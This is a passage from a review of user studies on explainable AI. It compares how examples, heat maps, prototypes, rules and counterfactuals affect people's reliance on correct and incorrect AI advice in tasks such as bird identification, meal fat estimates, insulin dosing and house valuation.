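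In the second part of the experiment, people saw four new birds with the explanation but without the AI's suggestion, which they had to guess. For one bird, the AI was wrong and both neighbours came from the species it had suggested. People with examples guessed the suggestion for this bird about 34 percentage points more often than people with SHAP. The experiment used only one picture for each combination of right or wrong advice and good or poor neighbours, so the size of that gap may be specific to that bird.

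Still, the two parts are consistent. A pair of similar birds makes it easy to see which species the AI predicted, but people also need to know how to tell that species from similar ones. In the terms of Chen, Feng and colleagues, the examples showed where the picture fell relative to the model's boundary, but participants had to work out the task's boundary themselves.

### Showing heat maps and examples together

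*Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study with users of the bird identification app Merlin, reports that participants often suggested combining several kinds of explanation. Some were dissatisfied with heat maps because they show which parts of a picture mattered but not why.

Experiments on identifying mushrooms seem to favour combining attributions with examples. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and Hinterreiter gave one group both kinds of explanation along with the AI's classification. This group made better decisions than people who had no explanation, and its trust in the AI was more appropriate. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues report a replication at an exhibition. The explanations again improved decisions but had no significant effect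 on trust.

Both experiments presented the two formats together, so they can't separate the formats' effects. Humer and colleagues' later comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the neighbours. The first experiment found no effect of people's knowledge of mushrooms on their performance, which is weak evidence against the idea that the benefit depends on prior knowledge.

Adding SHAP to examples did not help with identifying birds. The combined display had the lowest RSR and final accuracy of the four, although it did not differ reliably from examples alone. Casolin and colleagues suspect information overload. The two formats were also meant to carry the same information, since the SHAP heat maps highlighted similar features on the original bird and its neighbours, and a second format is more useful if it can contradict the first.

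### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can mislead even when the advice is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-stage bird identification task with 136 people. Everyone saw 12 birds, three for each combination of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation. For some participants the explanation was a sentence describing the bird, and for others it was the three most similar training pictures.

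A sentence counted as wrong if it did not fit the species the AI had named, for example if it described a cerulean warbler as having a grey head. Pictures counted as right if all three showed the named species, and as wrong if at least two showed other species. In one case the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler, but the pictures showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. As in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, the pictures had no labels, so only someone who could tell the species apart would notice the mismatch.

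Wrong explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). It also describes a follow-up on architectural styles, in which wrong written explanations harmed both people's decisions with the AI and their later ability to do the task alone.

Casolin and colleagues note that experts in Morrison's experiment were more easily misled when the AI was wrong and the pictures matched its wrong answer. An expert can see that all three pictures show the species the AI named and may treat this agreement as support for the AI, but the pictures agree with the label because the same network produced both.

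Some explanations that count as wrong in this experiment could have helped. The AI called one Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, while the three similar pictures all showed Tennessee warblers. Someone who compared them carefully could have found the right answer. Averaging such cases with ones like the Nashville warbler, where the pictures contradicted correct advice, hides two opposite effects.

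The balanced design also made mismatched explanations as common with right advice as with wrong advice, so noticing a mismatch could not help participants judge whether the AI was wrong. In practice it might help, because a network that puts a bird in the wrong species probably also finds neighbours of mixed species more often.

Morrison and colleagues' results show that people are vulnerable to bad explanations, but the experiment may understate how useful a mismatched picture would be in ordinary use. Before they selected their cases, the AI had named 1,609 of 1,864 birds correctly, an error rate of 14%. If mismatched pictures accompanied 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a person who saw a mismatch should raise their estimate of the chance of an error from 14% to 44%. In the experiment, the AI was wrong half of the time, and the chance of an error was 50% with or without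 a mismatch.

Everyone in the experiment saw some explanation, so it can't show whether people would have done better with the AI's answer alone. Morrison's team also did not compare sentences directly with pictures, because the two contain different information. The experiment's strength is that it compares how the same person responds to right and wrong explanations, which few other studies do.

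### Prototypes and heat maps

Some models reach their answers by matching pictures against prototypes, so in principle the matches are more trustworthy explanations than heat maps added afterwards. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the matches also help people recognise errors.

They studied two such models for identifying birds. ProtoPNet learns ten small image patches for each of 200 species, finds the region of a new picture that best matches each patch, and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether a patch is present and follows one of two branches until it reaches a species. They compared the explanations from both models with heat maps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a model that collects evidence from small regions of the picture.

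Fifty people took part in each test. In one task, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was right. The last column of the table covers only pictures that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Right species chosen from four |
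|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet heat map | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66% | 63% | 34% |

People believed more than half of the incorrect predictions with every method. The first two columns give a d′ of 0.53 for ProtoPNet, 0.50 for BagNet, 0.15 for Grad-CAM and 0.09 for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's prototypes and BagNet's heat maps therefore worked about equally well, while Grad-CAM's heat maps and ProtoTree's prototypes barely helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The choice between prototypes and heat maps evidently mattered less than the specific method. The methods also explained different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

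Grad-CAM's high score on the four-way task is misleading as evidence that it helps people catch errors. When the model's prediction was wrong, people chose the true species only 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not run this version of the task for the prototype models, so their evidence on whether prototypes help people catch errors comes only from the single-prediction task.

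One problem with prototypes is that models' similarity scores don't match people's judgments of similarity. People's ratings were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's scores (correlation 0.06) and had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. A person who can't see why a patch of wing matches a patch of another bird can't judge whether the match supports the prediction.

Participants judged the predictions of a simple test tree with 86.5% accuracy, so confusion about decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor result. Asking people to find the first step they disagreed with, instead of rating each match, made no difference to how well they judged ProtoTree.

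*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not accurately show how the models work. HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by species, whereas many prototype models use all the prototypes together. It also asked for finely graded ratings of a vague idea, and such ratings vary widely from person to person.

The objection limits what we can conclude from the results about the original models. However, Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and a single ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes with their source pictures, heat maps, scores and weights. Anyone who showed these models' explanations to ordinary users would probably have to simplify them too.

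A more serious limitation for judging advice is that participants saw no species names and there was no group without explanations. The researchers left out the names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds. A group with neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for choosing, so the researchers compared the results with guessing. This design measures how much people can learn from the explanation alone, but not what prototypes would add for a birdwatcher who is told which species the AI chose.

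Participants nevertheless said they would give up some accuracy to have explanations, though nothing in their performance justified doing so. On average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Why examples helped in some studies and not in others

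The clearest clue comes from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, in which neighbours seemed to help with everyday objects but did harm with dogs. The classifier, the procedure and the way of choosing neighbours were the same for both, but the categories differed in how much they looked alike. Differences between research teams can't explain the contrast, because both results come from the same experiment.

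The result from Casolin and colleagues fits here because bird species are more like dog breeds than like everyday objects. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that most often misled people in its experiment. With explanations from a nearest-neighbour classifier, 21 users failed to reject the label "western gull" for a California gull. More pictures of western gulls are unlikely to help someone who can't tell the two species apart.

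The studies also differed in what people knew about the neighbours. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, all three came from the category the AI had named, so if they didn't match the picture, the label was probably wrong. Casolin and colleagues drew their unlabelled neighbours from the whole training set. For ten of the 12 birds, both neighbours belonged to the species the AI had suggested, so they mostly seemed to confirm its advice. Without labels, participants also couldn't tell whether the AI had been right about those neighbours.

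Studies may disagree about heat maps partly because they used different methods to produce them. Nguyen and colleagues dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful, while Casolin and colleagues used SHAP as their only feature attribution. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods by asking 139 people whether a hidden prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, people thought the model was right in 78% of the cases where it was right and 58% of those where it was wrong. With SHAP, the figures were 34% and 22%.

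SHAP's maps thus made people doubt the model in general. This could be why Casolin's SHAP group had the lowest RAIR, and why examples looked better when compared with SHAP than with plain advice. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Labarta and colleagues showed people the true label, which people don't have when making real decisions. In their study, confidence scores led to the most accurate judgements, at 70%, compared with 60% for Grad-CAM, the best of the heat maps.

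A display's effect on accuracy also depends on how much of the advice is correct. Only a third of the labels in Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison were correct, so a display that made people more likely to accept labels would lower accuracy there but raise it on the ordinary mix of photographs. In the bird experiment, such a display left accuracy almost unchanged. Two studies can therefore differ on whether examples improve decisions even if people respond to the examples in the same way.

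## Experiments on food, health and house prices

Examples helped people judge pictures when a mismatch was easy to see. When a case is just a few numbers, there is less to see, and people may have to accept that an example is similar without being able to check. Experiments on medical advice and house prices test examples, rules and counterfactuals on cases like these.

### Rules and examples in advice on insulin

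Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked healthy adults to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation described three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group saw a system's advice without an explanation. A second group also saw a rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Instead of a rule, a third group saw two past situations, a similar one in which the same advice had been correct and a different one in which other advice had been correct.

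The first experiment measured how well 45 people understood the system. They studied 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice for 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor than the other two groups (p < 0.001), but the groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice (p = 0.264). People who had seen rules also rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations did. Across all participants, these ratings did not correlate significantly with either measure of actual understanding.

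In the second experiment, another 45 people used a system that was right two times out of three. Its rules were nearly correct but used some wrong thresholds. For example, the correct dose was lower for anyone planning more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the system took exercise into account only above 20 minutes. This is the gap between the model's boundary and the task's boundary that Chen, Feng and colleagues described. A rule shows people the 20-minute threshold, but they need to find the 17-minute one themselves. They could do so during 18 practice decisions, because they learned the correct dose after each one. They then made 30 more decisions with advice but no feedback.

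People followed the advice more often with rules (p = 0.049) and with examples (p < 0.001) than without an explanation. The result for rules is fragile because it depends on excluding one person who had followed only a third of the advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.192), although it was highest with examples. Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

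Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both formats persuade people to follow advice even when it is incorrect. They measured how often people followed all advice, correct and incorrect together, so this conclusion depends on a further step. With two possible answers and an AI that is right two times out of three,

change in F = 1.5 × (change in share of advice followed − change in accuracy)

where F is, as before, the share of incorrect advice that people accept. If an explanation raised following by 15 points and accuracy by 5, people would accept 15 points more of the incorrect advice, and also 15 points more of the correct advice. If accuracy rose as much as following did, they would accept no more incorrect advice than before. The significance tests make the first pattern more likely, but they don't establish it.

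People may have found the examples persuasive because of how the researchers chose them. Each example showed a similar situation in which the same advice had been right, even when the present advice was wrong. Someone planning 18 minutes of exercise might see a day with 15 minutes on which the system's advice had worked, but would not learn from it that the correct dose changes at 17 minutes.

### Judging how fatty a meal is

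Examples did better in an experiment where people could look at them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 18 of the plates.

The researchers compared two formats. The first showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar and that were on the same side of the threshold. They call this inductive because people have to work out what the plates have in common. The second, which they call deductive, listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. As with a rule, people reason from general facts about ingredients to the plate in front of them, but the list doesn't state an if-then condition.

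Of the 102 participants, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's advice, and 65 saw both formats, one for each half of the plates.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46% | – | – |
| Advice only | 68% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Advice and similar plates | About 74% | 78% | 63% |
| Advice and ingredients | About 73% | 81% | 48% |

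When the advice was wrong, people were significantly more accurate with similar plates than with ingredients (p = 0.01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The four similar plates showed food that was visibly not churros, so people could spot the mistake. The acceptance rates give a d′ of 1.10 for similar plates and 0.83 for ingredients. The one-stage design probably didn't inflate these figures much, because people without the AI did no better than guessing.

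It is less clear whether similar plates helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice better than no explanation did. Different acceptance rates could have produced the advice-only group's accuracy of 68%. If the group accepted 78% of the correct advice, it must have accepted 62% of the incorrect advice, and similar plates were a great improvement. If it accepted only 65% of the correct advice, it must have accepted 23% of the incorrect advice. Its d′ would then be 1.12, about the same as with similar plates, and the group shown similar plates would have been more accurate because it accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right.

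Explanations of either kind raised accuracy by six points over advice alone (p = 0.02). That p-value is probably too small, because the test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

### Predicting the AI and liking the explanation

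Researchers often evaluate explanations with a proxy task, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves. Buçinca and colleagues gave such a task to 183 other people, with the same plates and almost the same explanations. Participants saw the true fat content of each plate and guessed what the AI would decide.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
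|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% with either format | Similar plates better when the advice was wrong |
| Preferred format | Similar plates (62% of people) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted format | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |

Results from the proxy task did not indicate that one format would be better for catching errors, and they wrongly predicted which format people would prefer. When people made real decisions, most preferred and trusted the format with which they accepted more wrong advice.

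Participants weren't good at predicting the AI's answers, scoring 64%. They knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that it would answer correctly.

Predicting the AI's advice is a poor proxy for telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because people doing the prediction task already know the right answer. In a real decision, they have the advice and must work out the right answer themselves. A person could learn the insulin system's 20-minute exercise threshold and predict its advice every time, but would still accept the wrong dose when planning 18 minutes of exercise.

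Buçinca and colleagues add that a proxy task makes people attend to the explanation, because they can't do the task without it. Someone making a real decision can skip the explanation to save effort. A format that works well when people read the explanation closely may therefore help little in ordinary use.

Preference is also a flawed measure of appropriate reliance, because a convincing explanation will probably raise people's trust in advice and their acceptance of it, whether or not the advice is right. One participant in a follow-up study thought that if the AI had recognised steak, it would know more about the fat in steak than they did. That reasoning makes a list of ingredients reassuring, but it assumes that the AI recognised the food correctly.

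In the follow-up study, 11 people talked through their decisions aloud. Eight preferred similar plates, as in the proxy task. Many said errors were easier to spot with similar plates, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when they saw them. Some didn't notice that the food was different, and others thought it was similar enough. The researchers suspect that talking aloud made people think harder about the explanations. Eleven people are too few to overturn the result from the larger experiment, but their comments show that people can overlook a visible mismatch.

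### Counterfactuals in stroke rehabilitation

The study of seven therapists and ten laypeople mentioned earlier, *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023), also found that participants rated one display higher but made better decisions with the other. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink, and judged how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk. They answered first alone and then again after seeing an AI's score.

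Every participant used two displays. One compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three measurements with the highest SHAP scores. The other added written counterfactuals to this comparison, stating how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score. The experiment therefore tests what counterfactuals add to feature attribution, but it doesn't compare the two formats on their own and had no advice-only condition.

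Each person made eight decisions per display, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in five of them. This table shows how acceptance changed when people saw counterfactuals as well as attributions.

| Group | Incorrect advice accepted | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer of 35 (down 31 points) | 6 fewer of 21 (down 29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 fewer of 50 (down 56 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (down 13 points) |

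Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the net gain in right decisions. People accepted incorrect advice 39 fewer times and correct advice 10 fewer times, a gain of 29 out of 136 decisions. Therapists' acceptance rates for incorrect and correct advice fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that counterfactuals made them more sceptical of all advice. Laypeople seem to have become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

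Scepticism helped because the AI was usually wrong on the chosen cases. It performed much better in its own tests, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.93 for the range of movement and 0.79 for compensation. If acceptance changed by the same amounts with a better AI, counterfactuals would make therapists less accurate once the AI was right more than 52% of the time, and laypeople less accurate once it was right more than 81% of the time. These thresholds are only a rough guide because people would probably treat a better AI differently.

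The F1 scores of people's own answers raise a further doubt. When the AI was wrong, seeing its advice lowered everyone's scores:

| Group | Fall with attributions | Fall with attributions and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Laypeople | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

Laypeople's fall was only 4 points smaller with counterfactuals, but their rate of accepting incorrect advice was 56 points lower. If counterfactuals had caused the whole difference in acceptance, the falls would probably differ more. Perhaps people already disagreed with the AI more often in their first answers to the cases with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew counterbalanced the tasks to prevent such differences, but this works less reliably with so few people. Because F1 is not the same as the share of right answers, we can't tell how much of the difference was there from the start.

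The sample is too small to show how experts in general respond to counterfactuals. Even six out of seven therapists improving would not be statistically significant in a simple test that counts how many improved (p = 0.125). Each therapist saw just three pieces of correct advice per display, so the fall of 29 points represents six decisions in total. The results are a good reason to run a larger experiment, particularly with laypeople, but not a good reason to give therapists counterfactuals.

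Participants rated their trust in the AI at 74 out of 100 with attributions and 45 with counterfactuals. The counterfactual rating is closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 37.5%, and Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals may help people estimate accuracy. But participants also found counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and took 75 seconds per decision with them instead of 57. Frustration could have lowered their trust without improving their estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same rating of 45 would have looked like undertrust.

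### Similar patients and feature contributions in pregnancy care

Researchers in Ireland compared attributions with examples among health professionals. Nineteen obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives estimated the risk that pregnant women would develop gestational diabetes. For each patient, they gave one estimate from her details and another after an AI had classed her as high or low risk. The AI's advice came with a chart of SHAP scores for half of the patients and with the details of one similar patient for the other half.

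The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

High risk counted as 100% and low risk as 0%. An obstetrician who raised their estimate from 40% to 70% after seeing "high risk" would have a weight of 0.5. The measure can mislead when people already agree with the AI. Someone who estimated 80%, saw "high risk" and stayed at 80% would have a weight of 0, the same as someone who ignored the advice.

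People moved towards the advice by similar amounts whether they saw SHAP scores or a similar patient (p = 0.775). They didn't give correct advice significantly more weight than incorrect advice with either SHAP scores (p = 0.429) or a similar patient (p = 0.206), and with a similar patient they gave incorrect advice slightly more weight. Each person saw only one correct and one incorrect prediction per format, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It also had no advice-only condition.

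As with insulin, the choice of examples made errors hard to detect. The software picked the most similar patient whose outcome matched the AI's prediction. If the AI wrongly predicted diabetes, the display showed a woman who had developed it, even if several more similar women had not. Showing the most similar patients regardless of outcome would have given the obstetricians some evidence against a wrong prediction. One obstetrician objected that a comparison should use a large group of similar patients instead of one.

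Preferences were again a poor guide to behaviour. Ten of the 25 preferred SHAP scores, one preferred the similar patient, and 12 wanted both. But those who preferred SHAP scores did not give significantly more weight to advice that came with SHAP scores (p = 0.717).

### Counterfactual ranges for house prices

House price estimates are more or less accurate rather than simply right or wrong, so the question is whether people rely on the AI more when its estimate is closer to the actual price than their own. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* with 236 people and a model trained on Dutch housing data. One group saw only the model's price. The others also saw SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual.

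Both kinds of counterfactual described a house that the model would value at €50,000 less. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, within which the lower valuation would still hold. The range is meant to reveal more about how the model behaves than a single point does.

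The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, people saw the model's price and any explanation, estimated the true price, and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the model's price before seeing either.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should make the estimate. They saw neither the model's price nor an explanation before choosing.

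In the first part, people who saw interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people who saw only the model's price estimate. The difference was about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The differences for point counterfactuals (0.12, p = 0.079) and SHAP scores (0.10, p = 0.163) were not significant.

Röber and colleagues call this clear superiority for intervals, but they also report no significant differences between the explanation formats. The gap between interval and point counterfactuals is about 0.04. If the groups were of similar size, the published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.14, which is too large to show which of the two is better. The experiment shows only that intervals were better than no explanation.

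The smaller errors might not come from better discrimination either. As with Display A in the earlier invented example, people could have reduced their errors just by moving closer to the model's price on every house, if its prices were usually better than their own. People gave no estimate before seeing the model's price, so the data can't show whether they moved further toward that price when it was right.

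The researchers take the first result to mean that people understood the model better. But the second part measured understanding more directly, by asking people to predict the price the model would give, and no two groups differed significantly.

In the third part, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation (p < 0.01). The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features, because everyone then chose the AI most of the time. Röber and colleagues call choosing the AI "demonstrated trust". It is a better measure of trust than a questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether people can tell good AI advice from bad.

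Three invented participants illustrate the difference. Each judges 30 houses, and the AI's estimate would be closer than their own for 20 of them.

| Participant | Chose the AI when the AI was closer (of 20) | Chose the AI when they were closer (of 10) | Houses left to whoever was closer (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ben | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Carla | 14 | 1 | 23 |

Ben chooses the AI's estimate most often and does better than Ana, but each of them chooses it equally often whether or not it is closer. Carla chooses it less often than Ben and does much better, because she keeps her own estimates for the houses she can judge well. If interval counterfactuals make people like Ana act like Ben, they increase reliance and reduce average error without helping people tell when the AI is closer.

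The experiment can't distinguish Ben from Carla, because people gave their own estimates only for the houses they chose not to leave to the AI. Nobody knows how well they would have done on the others. Asking for an estimate on every house before the choice would have solved this. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether people's extra trust was warranted, because they did not vary the model's accuracy.

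### Adjusting the prices of similar houses

Estate agents often value a house by starting from the sale price of a similar one and correcting for the differences. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) turned this method into an explanation that combines examples with counterfactuals. The software starts from a real, similar house and changes one feature at a time until that house matches the one being valued. At each step, which the researchers call a trace adjustment, the model estimates how the price would change.

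In the paper's illustration, a similar house sold for $600,000:

| Change to the similar house | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$77,000 | $523,000 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$3,000 | $526,000 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$45,000 | $571,000 |

A second neighbour has an adjusted price of $662,000. The average of the two, weighted slightly towards the second because it is more similar, is $620,000. People can also check the steps. Adding $45,000 because a house is a twentieth of a mile closer to downtown seems too much, and someone who notices this might trust the total less.

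The display also shows what the model would have predicted for each neighbour. In the illustration, the model prices the house at $505,000. It undervalued the first neighbour by 8% and the second by 11%, so it has probably undervalued this house too. Correcting for errors of that size would raise the estimate to about $560,000. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant reasoned this way and raised their estimates when the model had undervalued all the neighbours. Another found the errors hard to use when some predictions were too high and others too low. These comments are direct evidence that printed outcomes can help people detect a model's errors, but they come from only a few people.

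The main experiment had 330 participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. They gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers took the middle of the range as their estimate. Everyone saw between one and four neighbours for each case, with one of four displays:

- The neighbours and an average of their prices.
- The neighbours and a linear formula fitted to them.
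- The neighbours with adjustments from LIME, made in a single step.
- The neighbours with trace adjustments.

People shown trace adjustments made smaller errors (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008) than people shown the other displays. The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another, so adding a formula or simple adjustments to the neighbours made no clear difference. People were more accurate with two neighbours than with one, but less accurate with four than with three. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly between displays.

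Part of the benefit may come from people simply accepting a more accurate adjusted price. In computer tests without participants, trace adjustments produced estimates closer to the true values than the other three methods did. One student described a similar strategy of checking whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then following the suggested price.

The adjusted price would still be useful to someone buying a house because it starts from real sales, so it contains information about the market that the model's prediction may not reflect. But it makes the display a second source of advice as well as an explanation of the first, so people also need to know when to trust the adjusted price. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well people did when the model's price or the adjusted price was far from the true price.

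None of the four groups saw the model's price alone. Adding two groups would help separate the benefit of a better price from the benefit of seeing how it was reached. One would see only the model's price, and the other would see that price and the final adjusted price, without the neighbours or the steps. If this second group did as well as people with the full display, the adjusted price itself would explain the gain. If people with the full display did better, particularly when the adjusted price was poor, the neighbours and steps would have helped them judge when to rely on it.

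## A think-aloud study of income and biography judgements

One of the students who valued houses raised an estimate after noticing that the model had undervalued every similar house. Chen, Liao and colleagues tested examples that give people the same kind of information, showing the AI's prediction and the true outcome for each similar case. They also asked people to reason aloud, so their study shows both how often people overrode the AI and how they came to do so.

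Most of the 26 participants worked in software, data science or research. Half used a census profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

Each person did five practice cases with feedback, judged 16 cases alone, and then judged the same 16 in a new order with the AI's prediction. Eight of these came with LIME attributions, shown as bars for income and coloured words for biographies. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data. The AI was right in five of the eight cases for each format (62.5%).

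### Accuracy with each format

The published counts of decisions allow a split by whether the AI was right.

| What people saw | Income: all cases | AI right | AI wrong | Biographies: all cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 73% | 41% | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and attribution | 60.6% | 86% | 18% | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and neighbours | 71.1% | 91% | 38% | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

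With neighbours, people were more accurate on both tasks than they had been alone and more accurate than the AI, which is complementary performance. With attributions, their accuracy rose about as much as it did with neighbours when the AI was right, but fell by about half when it was wrong. On the yes/no income task, the acceptance rates give a d′ of 1.03 for neighbours and 0.17 for attributions.

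Chen and colleagues treat their statistics as exploratory. Compared with unaided answers, neighbours raised accuracy on biographies (p = 0.04) and perhaps on income (p = 0.07). Attributions made no clear difference on either. These tests don't compare the formats with each other. In a rough calculation from the published standard errors, accuracy was higher with neighbours than with attributions by 10.5 points on income, plus or minus 10, and by 6.8 points on biographies, plus or minus 12.

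### Three routes to overriding the AI

Two researchers coded the recordings without knowing which decisions were correct. They found three routes by which people came to override a prediction.

One was a strong hunch about the answer. A participant who knew something about trucking disagreed with the AI about a truck driver's income, reasoning that hauling private goods is a tough job and pays well. People with a hunch this strong often paid little attention to the explanation.

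Participants also found fault with predictions by thinking about particular features. In one case, the AI classified a person as a teacher. A participant noticed that the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did the biographies of both neighbours, who were professors, and correctly rejected the AI's answer. The participant learned something about the task from the neighbours, which is less likely to happen with a list of influential words.

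People also overrode the AI because they saw signs that it was unreliable. One participant said that its predictions for the neighbours were "completely off from the actual income". Others distrusted predictions that seemed to depend on gender.

Each of these routes can also lead people to reject correct advice. For example, people shown feature attributions sometimes abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given, mainly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of one feature.

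More often, people shown attributions were right on their own and then accepted wrong advice from the AI. This happened in 18 decisions. In eight of these they said they had only a weak hunch, and in six they agreed with the explanation. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attributions disrupt people's intuition, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". But people might have abandoned the same answers after seeing a prediction with no explanation.

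### When the AI had been wrong about both neighbours

The neighbours' printed outcomes gave people an unusually clear warning. This table combines the two tasks and counts decisions made with neighbours.

| Neighbours the AI got wrong | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Final answer right | Decisions where the AI was right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 23 | 20 (87%) | 0 | – |
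| One | 22 | 5 (23%) | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Neither | 33 | 9 (27%) | 93 | 87 (94%) |

Whenever the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the current case. People nearly always ended up with the right answer in these 23 decisions. Fifteen of their first answers were already right, and they corrected seven of the eight wrong ones.

Nearly all of neighbours' advantage on wrong advice came from these 23 decisions. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, people with neighbours ended up right 25% of the time and people with attributions 21%. Their unaided accuracy on the two sets of cases was similar, at 42% and 40%.

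A single wrong neighbour was no sign that the AI was wrong, because it appeared in 28% of decisions where the AI was wrong and 28% of those where it was right. Chen and colleagues note that such a mixed pair did not seem to be a strong enough signal to make people override the AI, and on these figures people were right not to treat it as a warning.

Attributions also warned of a possible error when the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancelled out, but people rarely noticed. By the researchers' measure, the weights were close to balanced in 41 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong and, as false alarms, in 23 of the 130 where it was right. This warning covered more of the AI's errors than the wrong pairs of neighbours did.

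When the AI was wrong, people who saw attributions answered correctly 22% of the time if the weights were nearly balanced and 19% if they were not, so they hardly responded to how balanced the weights were. This counts against the earlier suggestion that attribution helped Wang and Yin's participants by showing them which predictions were uncertain, although those participants saw a different display.

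On income, the extra right answers with neighbours unexpectedly came from cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. In those cases, people ended up right 78% of the time with neighbours and 62% with attributions. They corrected six of the 21 mistakes they shared with the AI when shown neighbours, but only one of 25 when shown attributions. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they ended up right 58% of the time with either format.

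RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at first, so they would not reflect this benefit. On income, neighbours gave a lower RAIR than attributions (67% against 71%) and a higher RSR (50% against 43%). The formats differed more on biographies, where neighbours again gave a lower RAIR (58% against 72%) and a much higher RSR (75% against 41%).

### How far the result depends on the cases

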